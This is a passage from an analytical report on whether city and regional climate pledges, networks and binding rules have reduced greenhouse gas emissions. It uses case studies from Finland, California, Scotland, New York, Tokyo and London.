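- compulsory green building standards
- home solar installations
- spending on street lighting
- programmes to reduce waste or keep it out of landfill
- spending on paths for walking and cycling
- petrol sales
- the share of commuters who drive alone

Cities with climate plans did better on all eight measures than cities that had not joined the campaign, but none of these gaps held up once Millard-Ball accounted for other differences between the cities, using four statistical models where the data allowed it.

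The simple comparison between cities was misleading for home solar. Among cities with similar populations, incomes and politics, those with a plan had 13 more installations than those without, a large difference given that the median city had 20. The difference disappeared when Millard-Ball compared each city with its own past. Lasting features of the cities with plans, perhaps their roofs, electricity prices or an established solar trade, had encouraged installations regardless of the plans. The apparent effect on petrol sales depended on Berkeley and San Francisco, which had the lowest rates of driving alone in the sample in 1990, years before either adopted a plan.

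The climate plan did not always come first, either. Of the fifteen cities that had both a plan and compulsory green building standards by the end of 2009, eight had adopted the plan first, five the standards first, and two both in the same year.

Residents' politics explained much more. Corona, in southern California, scored low on measures of environmental voting and related attitudes. With Berkeley's scores and everything else unchanged, the number of green building projects the model predicted for Corona rose from 4.9 to 14.0. Greener voters apparently produced both the plans and many of the results. City staff in such places told Millard-Ball they rarely needed to invoke the plan, because colleagues and elected officials wanted green policies anyway.

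The statistics could have missed a factor, but it seems more likely to exaggerate a plan's effect than to hide it. For example, a mayor who suddenly becomes interested in climate change would probably adopt a plan and build cycle paths at the same time, which would make the plan look more effective than it was. The short period covered by the data is a bigger limitation. Many of the cities started climate planning between 2007 and 2009, and the data end between 2007 and 2010, depending on the measure. The study is therefore good evidence that the early differences between cities were due to selection, but weaker evidence about what a plan achieves over ten years.

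### Where researchers found an effect

The best evidence that joining a network lowers emissions comes from Finland. Municipalities that join the Hinku network promise, by council vote, to cut emissions by 80% between 2007 and 2030. They must also appoint a contact person, set up a working group and write an annual plan. In return they get expert help and contact with other members. Karhinen, Peltomaa and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of a climate network*, compared 37 members with other Finnish municipalities from 2005 to 2017. They estimated that members' emissions were 3.1% lower than they would have been outside the network, give or take 2.3 percentage points.

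The study has some advantages over the work on C40. Its emissions data use the same method for every municipality and focus on sources that a municipality can influence. Karhinen and colleagues also found no sign that emissions fell in the two years before a municipality joined. The largest reductions in individual sectors were in waste treatment (3.8%), where a municipality could plausibly make a difference, and electric heating (3.0%). The estimate for road traffic was close to zero.

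But the comparison is weaker than it appears, because the model does not directly subtract what happened to non-members in the same year, which is the main point of difference-in-differences. The published equation has a separate baseline for each municipality but no term for changes common to all municipalities in a given year. With such a term, the effects of the national coal, peat and electricity prices in the equation could not be estimated separately. Emissions fell in 292 of Finland's 310 municipalities over the period, and members count as members only in the later years, when emissions were lower almost everywhere. The estimated effect of Hinku may therefore include some of the general decline.

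The estimate also shrank as the researchers added controls. It was about 12% when they allowed only for weather and a separate energy-efficiency agreement, about 4.5% when they added population, income and education, and 3.1% with all the controls included. Better controls might shrink it further.

All four authors work for the institute that runs the network and calculates the emissions data. That is no reason to dismiss the result, and three of them acknowledge in the Finnish Environment Institute's *Seeking the effectiveness of Hinku status* that climate-aware municipalities may have been more likely to join. Members' and non-members' emissions moved in much the same way until 2012 and then diverged.

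An 80% cut over 23 years requires about 3.5 percentage points a year, so even if the 3.1% is right, membership produced slightly less than one year's progress toward the target. In interviews, representatives of some municipalities said they had joined without understanding how ambitious the target was, or had assumed that national policy would be enough to meet it. Still, the network has kept growing, and the Finnish Environment Institute now counts 99 member municipalities.

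The Finnish and C40 results conflict less than they seem to. A 3.1% cut for the average C40 member would be about 1.0 million tonnes, which lies inside two of the three C40 intervals. C40 membership could therefore have an effect as large as Hinku's that went undetected.

*Do municipal efforts 'move the needle' in reducing local greenhouse gas emissions?* examines two steps that climate networks often recommend, compiling an emissions inventory and employing sustainability staff. It uses difference-in-differences to compare US cities' emissions in 2010 and 2015. Emissions from fuel burned in homes fell significantly in cities that completed an inventory, compared with other cities. The paper's summary reports no such result for staff. Cities that compiled inventories may already have been on a different path, and the study can't check for parallel trends because it has no data from before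 2010. The effect was also on only one source of emissions, which is much less than an effect on the total.

Bjarne Steffen, Tobias Schmidt and Paul Tautorat used a financial database and Google Maps to study large solar power projects in 512 cities with more than a million people. In a summary for Climate Strategies, a research organisation, they report that C40 membership had a positive effect on such projects, but they found no such evidence for five other networks and two reporting platforms. They studied investment because it shows up years before any fall in emissions.

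C40 may well do more for its members than the other networks do, because it is more selective and offers more practical help. But because it is selective, the cities it admits might have built solar farms anyway. With eight tests, the result could also be a false positive. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about a third. And a solar farm inside the city limits lowers emissions only if fossil plants would otherwise have generated that power.

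### Missing a target and still cutting more

All these comparisons concern what a city does, whether or not it meets its target. Eisenack (2023), in *Why local governments set climate targets*, built a model in which a city that misses its target cuts emissions more than it would have without one, while a city that beats its target cuts them less. The model is theoretical and uses no data, but it shows why a list of met and missed targets can mislead.

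In the model, a city government chooses a target, t, and an actual cut, m, to make the following total as large as possible:

W = V(t) − T(t) + B(m) − C(m) − S(m, t)

V is the political value of the target, which is highest when the target matches what voters or lobbyists want. T is the cost of drawing it up. B and C are the local benefits and costs of cutting emissions. S is the political damage from a gap between the target and the actual cut, such as lost votes or a worse reputation. A city without a target weighs only B and C, so it cuts emissions until one more tonne would cost more than it is worth locally. It therefore cuts little, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world.

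An invented example shows how a target changes this. Suppose each percentage point of cuts brings the city 10 units of benefit, and the cost of the next point rises steadily, reaching 10 units once the city has cut 10%. Without a target, the city stops there. Now suppose its voters want a 40% target. The council gains by moving the target towards 40%, but loses as the gap between the target and the actual cut widens. If these two pressures are equally strong, the council does best with a target of 30% and a cut of 20%. It misses its target by 10 points but cuts twice as much as it would have without one.

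| City | Target voters want | Target set | Actual cut | Cut without a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen voters | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Keen voters, but no political cost for a gap | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Keen voters, with a political cost four times as high | 40% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| Reluctant voters | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |

The city with reluctant voters beats its target but cuts emissions less than it would have without one. Eisenack shows that, apart from borderline cases, this is true of every city that beats its target, while every city that misses its target cuts more than it would have without one.

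The second half of that result depends on the model's odd assumption that a government suffers politically for beating its target just as it does for missing it. Voters seem unlikely to punish a mayor for cutting emissions more than promised. Without a penalty for beating the target, the city with reluctant voters would set a 4% target to please them and cut 10% anyway, so the target would do no harm. The result for cities that miss their targets doesn't need this assumption, because it involves only the penalty for falling short.

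In the model, a target changes what a council does only if missing it hurts the council politically. In that case, a city whose voters want a higher target sets a higher one and also cuts more. Otherwise, as the second row of the table shows, the council promises whatever voters want and does what it would have done anyway. The available data look more like the second row than the first, since the size of the target had no relation to the size of the cut among the Covenant's smaller towns.

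Khan and Sovacool (2016), in *Testing the efficacy of voluntary urban greenhouse gas emissions inventories*, found much the same in a sample from a worldwide reporting platform. Cities with more ambitious commitments did not necessarily make steeper cuts, and those with long-term goals did no better than those without. Lot and colleagues put the sample at 25 cities, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of ambition. Cities did do better in countries with commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding targets for richer nations, but those countries differed from the rest in many other ways.

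The political penalty Eisenack describes also requires voters to know that a mayor has fallen short, which they can't know without an emissions inventory. At the end of 2020, about 70% of the European Union authorities with approved first-phase Covenant plans had no usable later inventory.

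## States and regions that can write their pledges into law

Unlike mayors, states and regions can often write a climate promise into law and make rules for the power stations, refineries and vehicles that produce the emissions. Many members of the Under2 Coalition have put a target into law, but fewer have also made companies responsible for meeting it. Making companies responsible seems to matter more than belonging to the coalition.

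### What the coalition measures

The Under2 Coalition's memorandum is not legally binding, and its clause on 2030 is as loosely worded as the one on 2050. Members agree to work towards interim targets, "preferably" in line with their fair share of a 45% global cut in carbon dioxide from 2010 levels, and "to the maximum extent possible". Since 2022, new signatories have also been formally required to complete the Ambition Tracker, a survey of their targets and plans, in full at least once (Under2 Coalition, 2024).

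In the tracker's 2021 pilot, 62 governments submitted data. Only 52 of them were members of the coalition, which counted more than 270 members the following year, so fewer than one in five had reported. More governments report through CDP, a global disclosure platform. The Under2 Coalition's *Accountability* page gives a figure of 108 states and regions for 2022 but does not show how many were members.

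The coalition's 2022 progress report drew on the pilot, and it did include some emissions data. In a filing with the UN, the Under2 Coalition (2022) set out the averages:

| Governments | Number with data | Average cut since base year |
|---|---|---|
| With a net-zero target | 26 | 15% |
| Without one | 7 | 8% |
| With a published climate plan | 16 | 21% |
| Without one | 13 | 3% |

The table can't support the coalition's conclusion that planning appears to do more for emissions than ambition alone. The average base year for governments with a target was 1999, but the number reporting a net-zero target rose from 18 in 2020 to 46 in 2021, so most of these targets were too new to have caused cuts made over the previous two decades. Some of the plans may be older, but a region with falling emissions and a well-staffed environment department is also more likely to publish a plan. And with only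 7 or 13 governments in a group, one or two fast-growing regions could shift the average a lot.

The filing also compares members' average cut of 16% with a 42% rise in global emissions between 1990 and 2015. Comparing members with neighbouring regions would be more useful.

The Under2 Coalition's tenth-anniversary report, *Keeping the Paris Agreement alive* (2025), no longer includes measured emissions. It lists 60 jurisdictions with net-zero targets, 30 completed projects and a fifteenfold growth in membership, and says 73% of members have transition plans. If all 60 jurisdictions are members, they make up about a third of the 183, although such targets were meant to be a baseline for membership. The closest figure to a climate result is an "annual emissions reduction potential" of about 2 billion tonnes, which is an estimate of what members could cut, not a record of what they have cut.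 In 2022 the coalition had put its potential at 3.3 to 3.9 billion tonnes a year by 2030.

*Subnational action to global impact* (Kaur, Patel and Quickfall, 2025), written by the coalition's staff, collects nearly 100 examples of climate action by states and regions and finds that almost half were policy instruments. It warns that this may indicate a "policy–implementation gap", meaning that governments have written policies they are not carrying out.

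### Members and non-members

No published study appears to compare the emissions of Under2 members with those of similar governments outside the coalition. Such studies exist for C40 and Hinku, though they have faults.

The closest attempt is a book by Tosun, Bulian and colleagues (2026), *Subnational Climate Leadership Dynamics Among Under2 Coalition Members*. It compares founding members with governments that joined later, in five countries, and counts policies and targets instead of tonnes of emissions. Tosun and colleagues conclude that membership mostly amplifies what a government was already doing. They studied only members, and they suggest that future research include non-members.

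The states and regions that joined the coalition were almost certainly more inclined to act on climate to begin with. According to the book's *Introduction* (2026), California and Baden-Württemberg both had climate laws before they founded the coalition, and all 17 American member states lean Democratic. In Maine, according to the chapter *Comparative Assessment* (2026), climate policy stalled under Governor Paul LePage and sped up under Governor Janet Mills, who also took the state into the coalition. A study comparing Maine before and after it joined would therefore credit the coalition with the effects of the change in governor.

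The U.S. Climate Alliance, a different coalition that the governors of Washington, New York and California launched in 2017, does compare its members with non-members. It reports that its members' net emissions fell by 24% between 2005 and 2023, while those of other states and territories fell by 16% (U.S. Climate Alliance, 2025). But the alliance didn't exist for the first 12 of those 18 years, and the figures don't show whether the gap widened after it was launched. The alliance attributes its long-term progress mainly to cleaner electricity. Its members' power-sector emissions fell by 45%, which could reflect state rules, cheap gas, federal subsidies or all of these.

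Whatever effect such coalitions have, their members have cut emissions too slowly to meet their pledges. Data-Driven EnviroLab, a research group, reported in 2023 that cities and regions with pledges were cutting emissions by a median of 1.6% a year and needed to double that rate. EDF (2023), an American environmental group, projected that 25 states with climate commitments would together emit more between 2020 and 2030 than those commitments allow.

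### California's cap

California has the best-known success. Assembly Bill 32, passed in 2006, required the state to bring emissions back to their 1990 level, 431 million tonnes, by 2020. According to the California Air Resources Board's *California Greenhouse Gas Emissions from 2000 to 2023* (2025), emissions fell to 428.3 million tonnes in 2014, six years early, and have stayed below the limit since. The Under2 memorandum didn't exist until 2015, so the coalition can't be the reason California met its target early.

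The date California met its target depends on the edition of the inventory, because the California Air Resources Board recalculates emissions for every past year when its methods or data change. An older series, *Data used to generate figures in the California Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, puts 2014 emissions at 443.0 million tonnes and shows the state meeting its target in 2016. In both versions, the state met the target early.

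California backs its target with a cap-and-trade programme, which has bound large emitters since 2013. The state issues a limited number of allowances and reduces the number over time. Companies must hand in one allowance for every tonne they emit, and those that run short can buy more from companies with spares. A company that misses the deadline owes four allowances for each one it failed to hand in. The largest emitters must also report their emissions and have a third party verify them, as the California Air Resources Board's *Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting 2024 Emissions Year Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The programme is fully mandatory, and its data are much better than those in a typical city's inventory.

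The older series shows that the cap can't explain the whole decline. Emissions fell by 72.5 million tonnes between their peak in 2004 and 2019. More than half of that drop, 39.4 million tonnes, came before the cap took effect, including 29.7 million in 2009, during a deep recession. But emissions didn't climb back when the economy recovered. Between 2000 and 2023, California's economic output grew by 81%, while emissions per dollar of output fell by 57%. The cap was one of several policies that could have held emissions down.

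California's total emissions fell by 11.2 million tonnes in 2023, including 6.5 million from transport. The board attributes the transport cut mainly to diesel from non-fossil sources, which rose from 41% to 56% of the diesel used on roads in a single year. California has a separate fuel standard for this, which requires suppliers to lower the emissions from making and burning their fuel. The true saving is probably smaller than reported, because the state inventory leaves out emissions released elsewhere in producing the fuel. The electricity figures are more reliable because the inventory counts emissions from imported power, so replacing a gas plant with coal power from a neighbouring state would not lower the reported total. Solar generation grew by 6.9% in 2023, and generation from fossil fuels fell by 3.9%.

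Shen (2026) tried to isolate the effect of carbon markets with a difference-in-differences study of California and the states in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a cap on power-station emissions in the north-east. The effects varied widely, with significant reductions in Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and New Jersey, but not everywhere. The size of any effect presumably depends on how tight the cap is and how easily power companies can switch fuels.

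California's next target is much harder. A 2016 law requires emissions at least 40% below the 1990 level by 2030, or about 260 million tonnes, and a 2022 law requires a cut of at least 85% by 2045. In 2023 the state emitted 360.4 million tonnes. To reach 260 million by 2030, it would have to cut emissions by about 4.6% a year, up from an average of 1.9% since 2014. Emissions fell by 3.9% in 2024, about twice the earlier average but still less than the required rate.

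The politics have also become harder. In 2025 the legislature extended the cap to 2045 and renamed it Cap-and-Invest, but Walters (2026) argues in *As costs rise Californians' support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions wanes* that worries about the cost of living are now slowing the programme. The state met its target of returning to 1990 emission levels years early, but it may well miss its target for a deep cut.

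### Scotland's abandoned target

Scotland had stricter targets than California but weaker enforcement. Its parliament passed a climate act in 2009 and tightened it in 2019, setting legal targets of a 75% cut from 1990 levels by 2030 and net zero by 2045. The act also set annual targets. If Scotland missed one, ministers had to explain why to parliament and propose ways to make up the difference, but nobody could fine them.

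Scotland missed eight of the twelve annual targets up to 2021. By 2022 its emissions had fallen to about half their 1990 level, but that took 32 years, and the 2030 target required halving them again in eight. The first halving was also easier. Scotland's last coal-fired power station closed in 2016, and much of the policy that cleaned up its electricity, including carbon pricing and the main subsidies for wind farms, came from the British government in London. The remaining emissions come mostly from transport, farming, industry and heating, where cuts require millions of people to replace their cars or boilers.

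In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee, the official adviser to the UK's governments, concluded that Scotland's 2030 target was no longer credible. The Scottish government announced in April that it would drop the target, and in November the Scottish Parliament replaced the annual and interim targets with carbon budgets, which limit total emissions over five years. The first budget, for 2026 to 2030, requires emissions to average 57% below the 1990 level. The law still requires Scotland to reach net zero by 2045.

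The change has some merit. A five-year budget evens out the effect of cold winters, and a target that officials know they will miss is a poor guide to how many heat pumps to install. But parliament removed the target six years before it was due, when meeting it would have required unpopular measures, so Scotland will never formally miss it.

The law did more than a bare pledge would have. It required yearly figures and outside advice, so the failure became public well before 2030, and ministers needed a vote in parliament to abandon the target. The decision to abandon it helped break up the governing pact between the Scottish National Party and the Greens, and the first minister, Humza Yousaf, announced his resignation before the end of April. Eisenack's model depends on this kind of political penalty, which was severe in Scotland but still didn't save the target.

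Scotland co-chaired the Under2 Coalition when the Climate Group announced the move to net zero in 2021. The coalition's anniversary report came out a year after the repeal. Its profile of Scotland praises the restoration of 45,000 hectares of peatland and a fund for regions moving away from oil and gas, but doesn't mention emissions targets.

### New York's missing rules

On paper, New York's law fixes the weakness in Scotland's. The Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019 requires emissions cuts of 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 and 85% by 2050, and zero-emissions electricity by 2040. It also requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to issue regulations that ensure compliance. EDF contrasts this with Minnesota, which put targets into law in 2007 but never directed any agency to regulate emissions, and remains far from meeting its targets.

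New York's regulations were due by 1 January 2024. The department had worked on a cap-and-invest programme resembling California's, but it missed the deadline, and in early 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul postponed the programme. Environmental groups sued, and in October 2025 a state judge ruled that the department had broken the law and ordered it to issue the regulations by February 2026. The state appealed, and more than six years after the act passed, the department still had not issued the regulations central to it.

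By the state's own count, New York's emissions in 2022 were only about a tenth below the 1990 level. That figure isn't directly comparable with California's, because New York includes emissions from producing the fuel it imports and gives methane more weight, measuring its warming effect over 20 years instead of 100. Even so, a 40% cut by 2030 looked out of reach. New York does have rules for some emitters through the north-eastern cap on power-station emissions. But that cap predates the 2019 act and doesn't cover cars or boilers, so it isn't evidence of what the act has achieved.

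Because the act placed a legal duty on the state, private groups could sue, which nobody can do over the Under2 memorandum, and they won. But a judge can only enforce the act as it stands, and the legislature can change the deadline, the target or the method of counting emissions while an appeal is under way. Anyone relying on New York's targets therefore needs to check the current text of the act rather than the 2019 version.

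### Who has to obey

A target in law and a rule on emitters place the duty on different people. The target tells a government what total to reach. The rule tells a company what it must do this year, and what it will owe if it doesn't. Governments can have either one without the other:

| | Emissions target in law | Main rule on emitters | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Cap on large emitters | Met its 2020 target early; behind the pace for 2030 |
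| Scotland | Yes | UK-wide carbon market for power and industry | Missed most annual targets; repealed the one for 2030 |
| New York | Yes | Cap on power stations; wider rules overdue | Far from its 2030 target |
| Minnesota | Yes, since 2007 | None required by the 2007 law | Missed its 2015 target |
| New Hampshire | No | Cap on power stations | Significant cut from the cap, according to Shen |

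The most telling comparison, between New Hampshire and Minnesota, suggests that a modest rule can achieve more than an ambitious target. New Hampshire has no binding target, and *Comparative Assessment* treats it as a laggard for that reason, yet it is among the states where Shen found that a carbon market had lowered emissions. Minnesota had targets for years but no instruction to regulate, and it missed them. Two states prove very little, though. New Hampshire's cap covers only power stations, and some of the generation it discouraged may have moved to states outside the scheme.

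Governments can also repeal rules. Ontario, a founding member of the Under2 Coalition, left its carbon market in 2018 after a change of government. The new government also cancelled 750 renewable energy projects. British Columbia, another founder, repealed its carbon tax in 2025, even though *Comparative Assessment* reports that the tax had some early success in reducing emissions. A rule may even be easier to attack than a pledge, because drivers notice a carbon tax every time they buy petrol, while a target for 2045 costs nobody anything today.

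A rule can have lasting effects. Ontario finished phasing out coal power in 2014, and the government that scrapped the province's climate policies four years later didn't reopen the plants. A repealed target has much less lasting effect, unless it has already led to rules or investment.

The other difference is who can change the obligation. When Scotland's ministers were going to miss their target, they asked parliament, where their own party was the largest, to remove it. A refinery in California that runs short of allowances can lobby for a looser cap, but it has to buy more in the meantime.

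## What city rules with penalties have cut

City governments can also regulate polluters directly, though usually only for buildings and vehicles inside their own borders. Tokyo has capped emissions from its largest buildings since 2010, New York has set limits for its large buildings since 2024, and London charges drivers of older vehicles. Most people obey these rules. It is much less clear how much the rules have cut emissions, and estimates for Tokyo range from almost nothing to about 7% of the emissions covered.

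### The five parts of a municipal mandate

To enforce an emissions rule on a building owner, a city needs legal authority over the site, a meter or other record of the energy used there, a duty on the owner to report that record, an inspector to check it, and a penalty for breaking the rule. Climate networks have emissions inventories, which are their equivalent of the meter and the reporting duty, but they have little in the way of legal authority, inspections or penalties.

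| Part | Tokyo's cap | New York's Local Law 97 | London's Ultra Low Emission Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | City ordinance on large sites | City law on large buildings | Mayor's power to charge for road use |
| Meter | Fuel, heat and electricity used | Energy used in a year | Cameras that read number plates |
| Reporting duty | Annual report by the owner | Annual report by the owner | None, because the cameras identify the vehicle |
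| Inspector | Private verifiers registered with the city | City auditors | Transport for London |
| Penalty | Order to make up the shortfall, then a fine and the cost of credits | $268 per tonne above the limit | £12.50 a day, and a fine for not paying it |

A system for measuring emissions can take years to set up. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Tokyo Cap-and-Trade Program* (2026), the city made large sites report their emissions from 2002, began rating the sites and publishing the results in 2005, and used the data it had collected to make cuts compulsory only in 2010. New York's building owners also reported their energy use for years before the city's limits took effect.

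### How Tokyo caps its large buildings

Tokyo's scheme covers about 1,200 sites, of which roughly 1,000 are offices, shops and other commercial buildings. A site comes under the cap once its annual energy use has been equivalent to at least 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil, or about 6.7 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, for three years running. The scheme counts the emissions from generating a site's electricity, because an office block burns little fuel itself.

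The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Tokyo Cap-and-Trade Program for Large Facilities* (2025) sets out how to calculate the cap, which applies to five years at a time:

Cap = base-year emissions × (1 − required cut) × 5

A site with base-year emissions of 10,000 tonnes and a required cut of 50% may emit 25,000 tonnes in total over five years. It could emit 7,000 tonnes in the first year and 3,000 in the last, so the owner can wait until an old boiler needs replacing. For offices, the required cut was 8% in 2010 to 2014, 17% in 2015 to 2019 and 27% in 2020 to 2024, and it is 50% for 2025 to 2029. Factories have slightly lower requirements.

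A private agency registered with the city must verify the base-year figure and each annual report. Sites that cut more than required earn credits, which they can sell to sites that fall short. A site has 18 months after the end of each period to make up any shortfall. If it doesn't, the city orders it to cut 1.3 times the missing amount. If the site ignores the order, the city publishes the violation, fines the site up to ¥500,000, buys the missing credits and charges the site for them.

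That bill would be small at recent prices. Suppose a site is 1,000 tonnes short and ignores the order. In August 2025 the most commonly traded credits cost between ¥170 and ¥1,000 a tonne, so 1,300 credits would cost at most ¥1.3 million. With the maximum fine, the owner would pay at most ¥1.8 million, or about $12,000 at 150 yen to the dollar. A company that owns an office tower would probably worry more about the publicity.

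Every site complied in both of the first two periods. In the first, 91% of sites met their caps through their own cuts, and the rest used credits or similar means. The deadline for the third period was the end of September 2026. The city had estimated in March that 78% of sites would comply without credits.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2026) reports that covered sites emitted 11.42 million tonnes in the 2024 fiscal year, 31% below their base-year emissions. Almost all of that fall came before 2020. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, annual emissions stayed between 11.07 and 11.42 million tonnes.

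The 31% overstates what the scheme achieved, partly because owners could choose any three consecutive years from 2002 to 2007 as their base and tended to choose years with high emissions. *Urban Low-Carbon Leadership and State Rescaling* (2026), a review of the scheme, found that emissions at covered sites were already 13% below base-year levels by 2010, the scheme's first year. That was more than the 8% cut required of offices.

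The city also calculated emissions from electricity with a fixed factor in each of the first three periods. After the March 2011 earthquake and the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel, so each kilowatt-hour caused more emissions. The official figures left out this increase. *Essays on Market-Based Climate Policy Evaluation* (Abe, 2022) shows that with the actual factors, the sites' emissions after 2011 were higher than in 2010. A fixed factor is fair to owners, who don't run the power stations, but it means the reported cut mostly measures energy saved.

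### How much of the fall was due to the scheme

The earthquake caused power shortages, rolling blackouts and official appeals to save electricity. Businesses supplied by Tokyo's power company also paid 12.4% more for electricity in 2013 than in 2010. Emissions from covered sites fell from 13% below base-year levels in 2010 to 22% below in 2011, although the cap didn't change. The share of sites taking measures to save energy on lighting rose from 27% in 2009 to 63% in 2011.

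Wakabayashi and Kimura (2018), in *The impact of the Tokyo Metropolitan Emissions Trading Scheme*, compared covered sites with others and interviewed the companies. Emissions at covered sites fell by an average of 14% between 2009 and the end of the scheme's first period, but the researchers concluded that the main causes lay outside the scheme. They thought the city's advice to owners had done more to cut emissions than credit trading had.

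Arimura and Abe (2019), in *The Impact of the Tokyo Emissions Trading Scheme on Office Buildings*, objected that this analysis had ignored the price of electricity. They surveyed the owners of 824 large office buildings across Japan, received 414 replies, and used difference-in-differences to compare Tokyo with other regions from 2009 to 2013. Tokyo's power company also supplies several prefectures without a cap, which helped them separate the scheme's effect from that of higher prices. They estimated that the scheme cut emissions by 6.7% and that higher electricity prices cut them by another 6.4%. But their data include only one year before the scheme began, so they could not check whether emissions in Tokyo and the other regions had been following parallel trends until then.

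Abe's thesis includes a longer study, also written with Arimura, that covers 2007 to 2018. It matches regulated sites with unregulated ones in the same industry that used similar amounts of electricity in 2007. Electricity use fell about as much at the matched sites elsewhere as at the regulated sites. The six estimates of the rules' effect, for two periods and three comparison groups, range from a 1% cut to a 6% cut, and none is statistically significant.

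These two results don't necessarily conflict. The longer study had electricity data for only 176 regulated sites, so its estimates are imprecise. For the first period, it gives three 95% intervals, one for each comparison group. At one end they show cuts of 8 to 11%, and at the other, rises of 2 or 3%. The office study's estimate for electricity alone, a cut of 5.8%, lies inside all three, so the longer study's results don't rule it out.

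The price of credits is better evidence that the cap was loose. It dropped from about ¥10,000 a tonne in 2011 to ¥540 in 2020. In the first period, sites cut about 10.1 million tonnes more than they had to, while the sites that fell short needed only 0.19 million. The low price suggests that few owners had to do anything expensive, though the scheme may still have achieved something if the city's advice led owners to cheap savings.

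The scheme seems most likely to have cut emissions at the covered sites by a few percent in its first period. It covers around 20% of the metropolitan area's emissions, according to ICAP's *Japan*, a profile by an international forum on carbon markets. A 6% cut at those sites would lower Tokyo's total by a little over 1%.

The current period may show what a tight cap does, since offices now have to cut by 50%. But the city now also uses the actual emissions of the electricity each site buys and lets owners count renewable energy certificates, so a site could meet much of its cap by changing supplier or buying certificates, without using less energy.

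### The scheme next door without a penalty

Saitama, the prefecture north of Tokyo, started a similar scheme in 2011. It has caps, annual reports and tradable credits. It publishes the names of sites that miss their targets but doesn't fine them. Even so, 599 of its 608 sites met their targets in the first period.

Comparing the two prefectures gives a rough test of what a penalty adds. In *Impact of Regional Emission Trading Systems on a Firm's Overall Carbon Footprint*, Arimura summarises a study, conducted with Taisuke Sadayuki, of about 15,000 large sites between 2009 and 2014. Regulated sites cut emissions by an average of 5.7% in Tokyo and 1.6% in Saitama. The penalty might account for the difference of about 4 percentage points, but so might the types of site. Most of Tokyo's regulated sites are offices and shops, while most of Saitama's are factories, where saving energy may be harder.

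Other estimates for Saitama vary widely. Yang and Arimura (2026), in *Assessing the impact of Saitama Emissions Trading Scheme on energy consumption*, found no significant difference in energy use between regulated and unregulated sites up to 2018. Compared with sites in neighbouring Gunma alone, however, the change in emissions at Saitama's sites was up to 19 percentage points more favourable by 2014. The Saitama results are too far apart to show whether the penalty matters.

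The companies in Sadayuki and Arimura's study also cut emissions by an average of 2.5% at their sites in prefectures with no scheme. The researchers think companies applied what they had learned under the caps. If so, comparisons with unregulated sites will understate what the schemes achieved. But companies with offices in central Tokyo may have been keener to save energy anyway, which would be a selection effect.

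### New York's charge per tonne

New York City's Local Law 97, passed in 2019, limits the yearly emissions of most buildings larger than 25,000 square feet, roughly the size of a block of 25 to 30 flats. The limit depends on a building's floor area and use. For flats, it is 6.75 kilograms per square foot from 2024 to 2029 and about 3.35 from 2030 to 2034. Owners calculate their emissions from their energy bills and owe $268 for each tonne above that year's limit.

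A hypothetical 100,000-square-foot block of flats burns 90,000 therms of gas and uses 900,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity each year. The city's emissions factor for electricity halves in 2030 because the city expects a cleaner grid, but the factor for gas stays the same.

| | A year in 2024 to 2029 | A year in 2030 to 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from gas (tonnes) | 478 | 478 |
| Emissions from electricity (tonnes) | 260 | 131 |
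| Total | 738 | 609 |
| Limit | 675 | 335 |
| Excess | 63 | 274 |
| Charge at $268 a tonne | $16,884 | $73,432 |

The owner could pay the first charge for years without much trouble. The second might make a new heating system worth considering, though replacing a large building's boilers can cost millions of dollars. Even so, New York's charge is far higher than Tokyo's, at $268,000 a year for an owner 1,000 tonnes over the limit.

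The penalty for not reporting is even higher, at $0.50 per square foot a month, according to *Local Law 97 Compliance Services in NYC*, a guide from the consultancy The Cotocon Group. The invented block would owe $50,000 a month, about three times its yearly charge for exceeding the limit.

The first reports, covering 2024, were due in May 2025, but the city accepted them until the end of December. According to the New York City Department of Buildings' *New Compliance Data Shows Impact of Local Law 97 to Improve Sustainability* (2026), owners had filed reports for about 93% of the private properties covered, including 95% of offices and 81% of religious buildings. Owners of about 1,400 properties had filed nothing, and the city had begun sending notices that gave them 60 more days.

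The announcement's 93% figure is the share of properties with a report. It doesn't measure emissions, despite the word "impact" in the title. The department was still auditing filings from about 28,000 buildings and planned to publish the effect on emissions later in 2026. In May, The Real Deal's *Talking Local Law 97 with DOB head Ahmed Tigani* (2026) described the department as still sorting through the first wave of data.

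The current limits probably forced few cuts. *NYC's Landmark Local Law 97* (Buildings, 2025) reports that the Urban Green Council, a non-profit, found that 94% of apartment buildings and 93% of offices met the 2024 limits. Some owners may have improved their buildings after 2019 to meet them, but these figures don't show how many did.

Owners above the limit have several ways to comply without cutting emissions at once:

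- They can buy offsets from a city fund at $268 a tonne, the same price as the charge. The money pays for efficiency work in rent-regulated housing. The first round raised $1,460,048, enough to cover about 5,450 tonnes.
- They can show that they are making good-faith efforts, for example by filing a plan to meet the limits later. This can give them up to two more years.
- Many rent-regulated buildings and houses of worship can carry out a fixed list of energy-saving measures instead of meeting the limit. SiteCompli's *Local Law 97 Notices of Deficiency Issued* gives the penalty for failing to comply as $10,000, with another $10,000 for not submitting the report on time.

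Reports for 2025 were due on 1 May 2026, with a grace period until the end of June and extensions available until 29 August.

The limits for 2030 are much stricter. According to Rimkus' *What is NYC Local Law 97?*, the city's comptroller projected from 2019 data that over 70% of covered buildings would exceed them. If the share is still about that high in 2029, tens of thousands of owners will have reason to ask the city council for a delay.

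### London's charge on older vehicles

London opened its Ultra Low Emission Zone in the city centre in April 2019 and extended it to every borough by August 2023. Drivers whose vehicles fail the emissions standards pay £12.50 for each day they drive in the zone. Most of these vehicles are diesel cars from before 2015 and petrol cars from before 2006.

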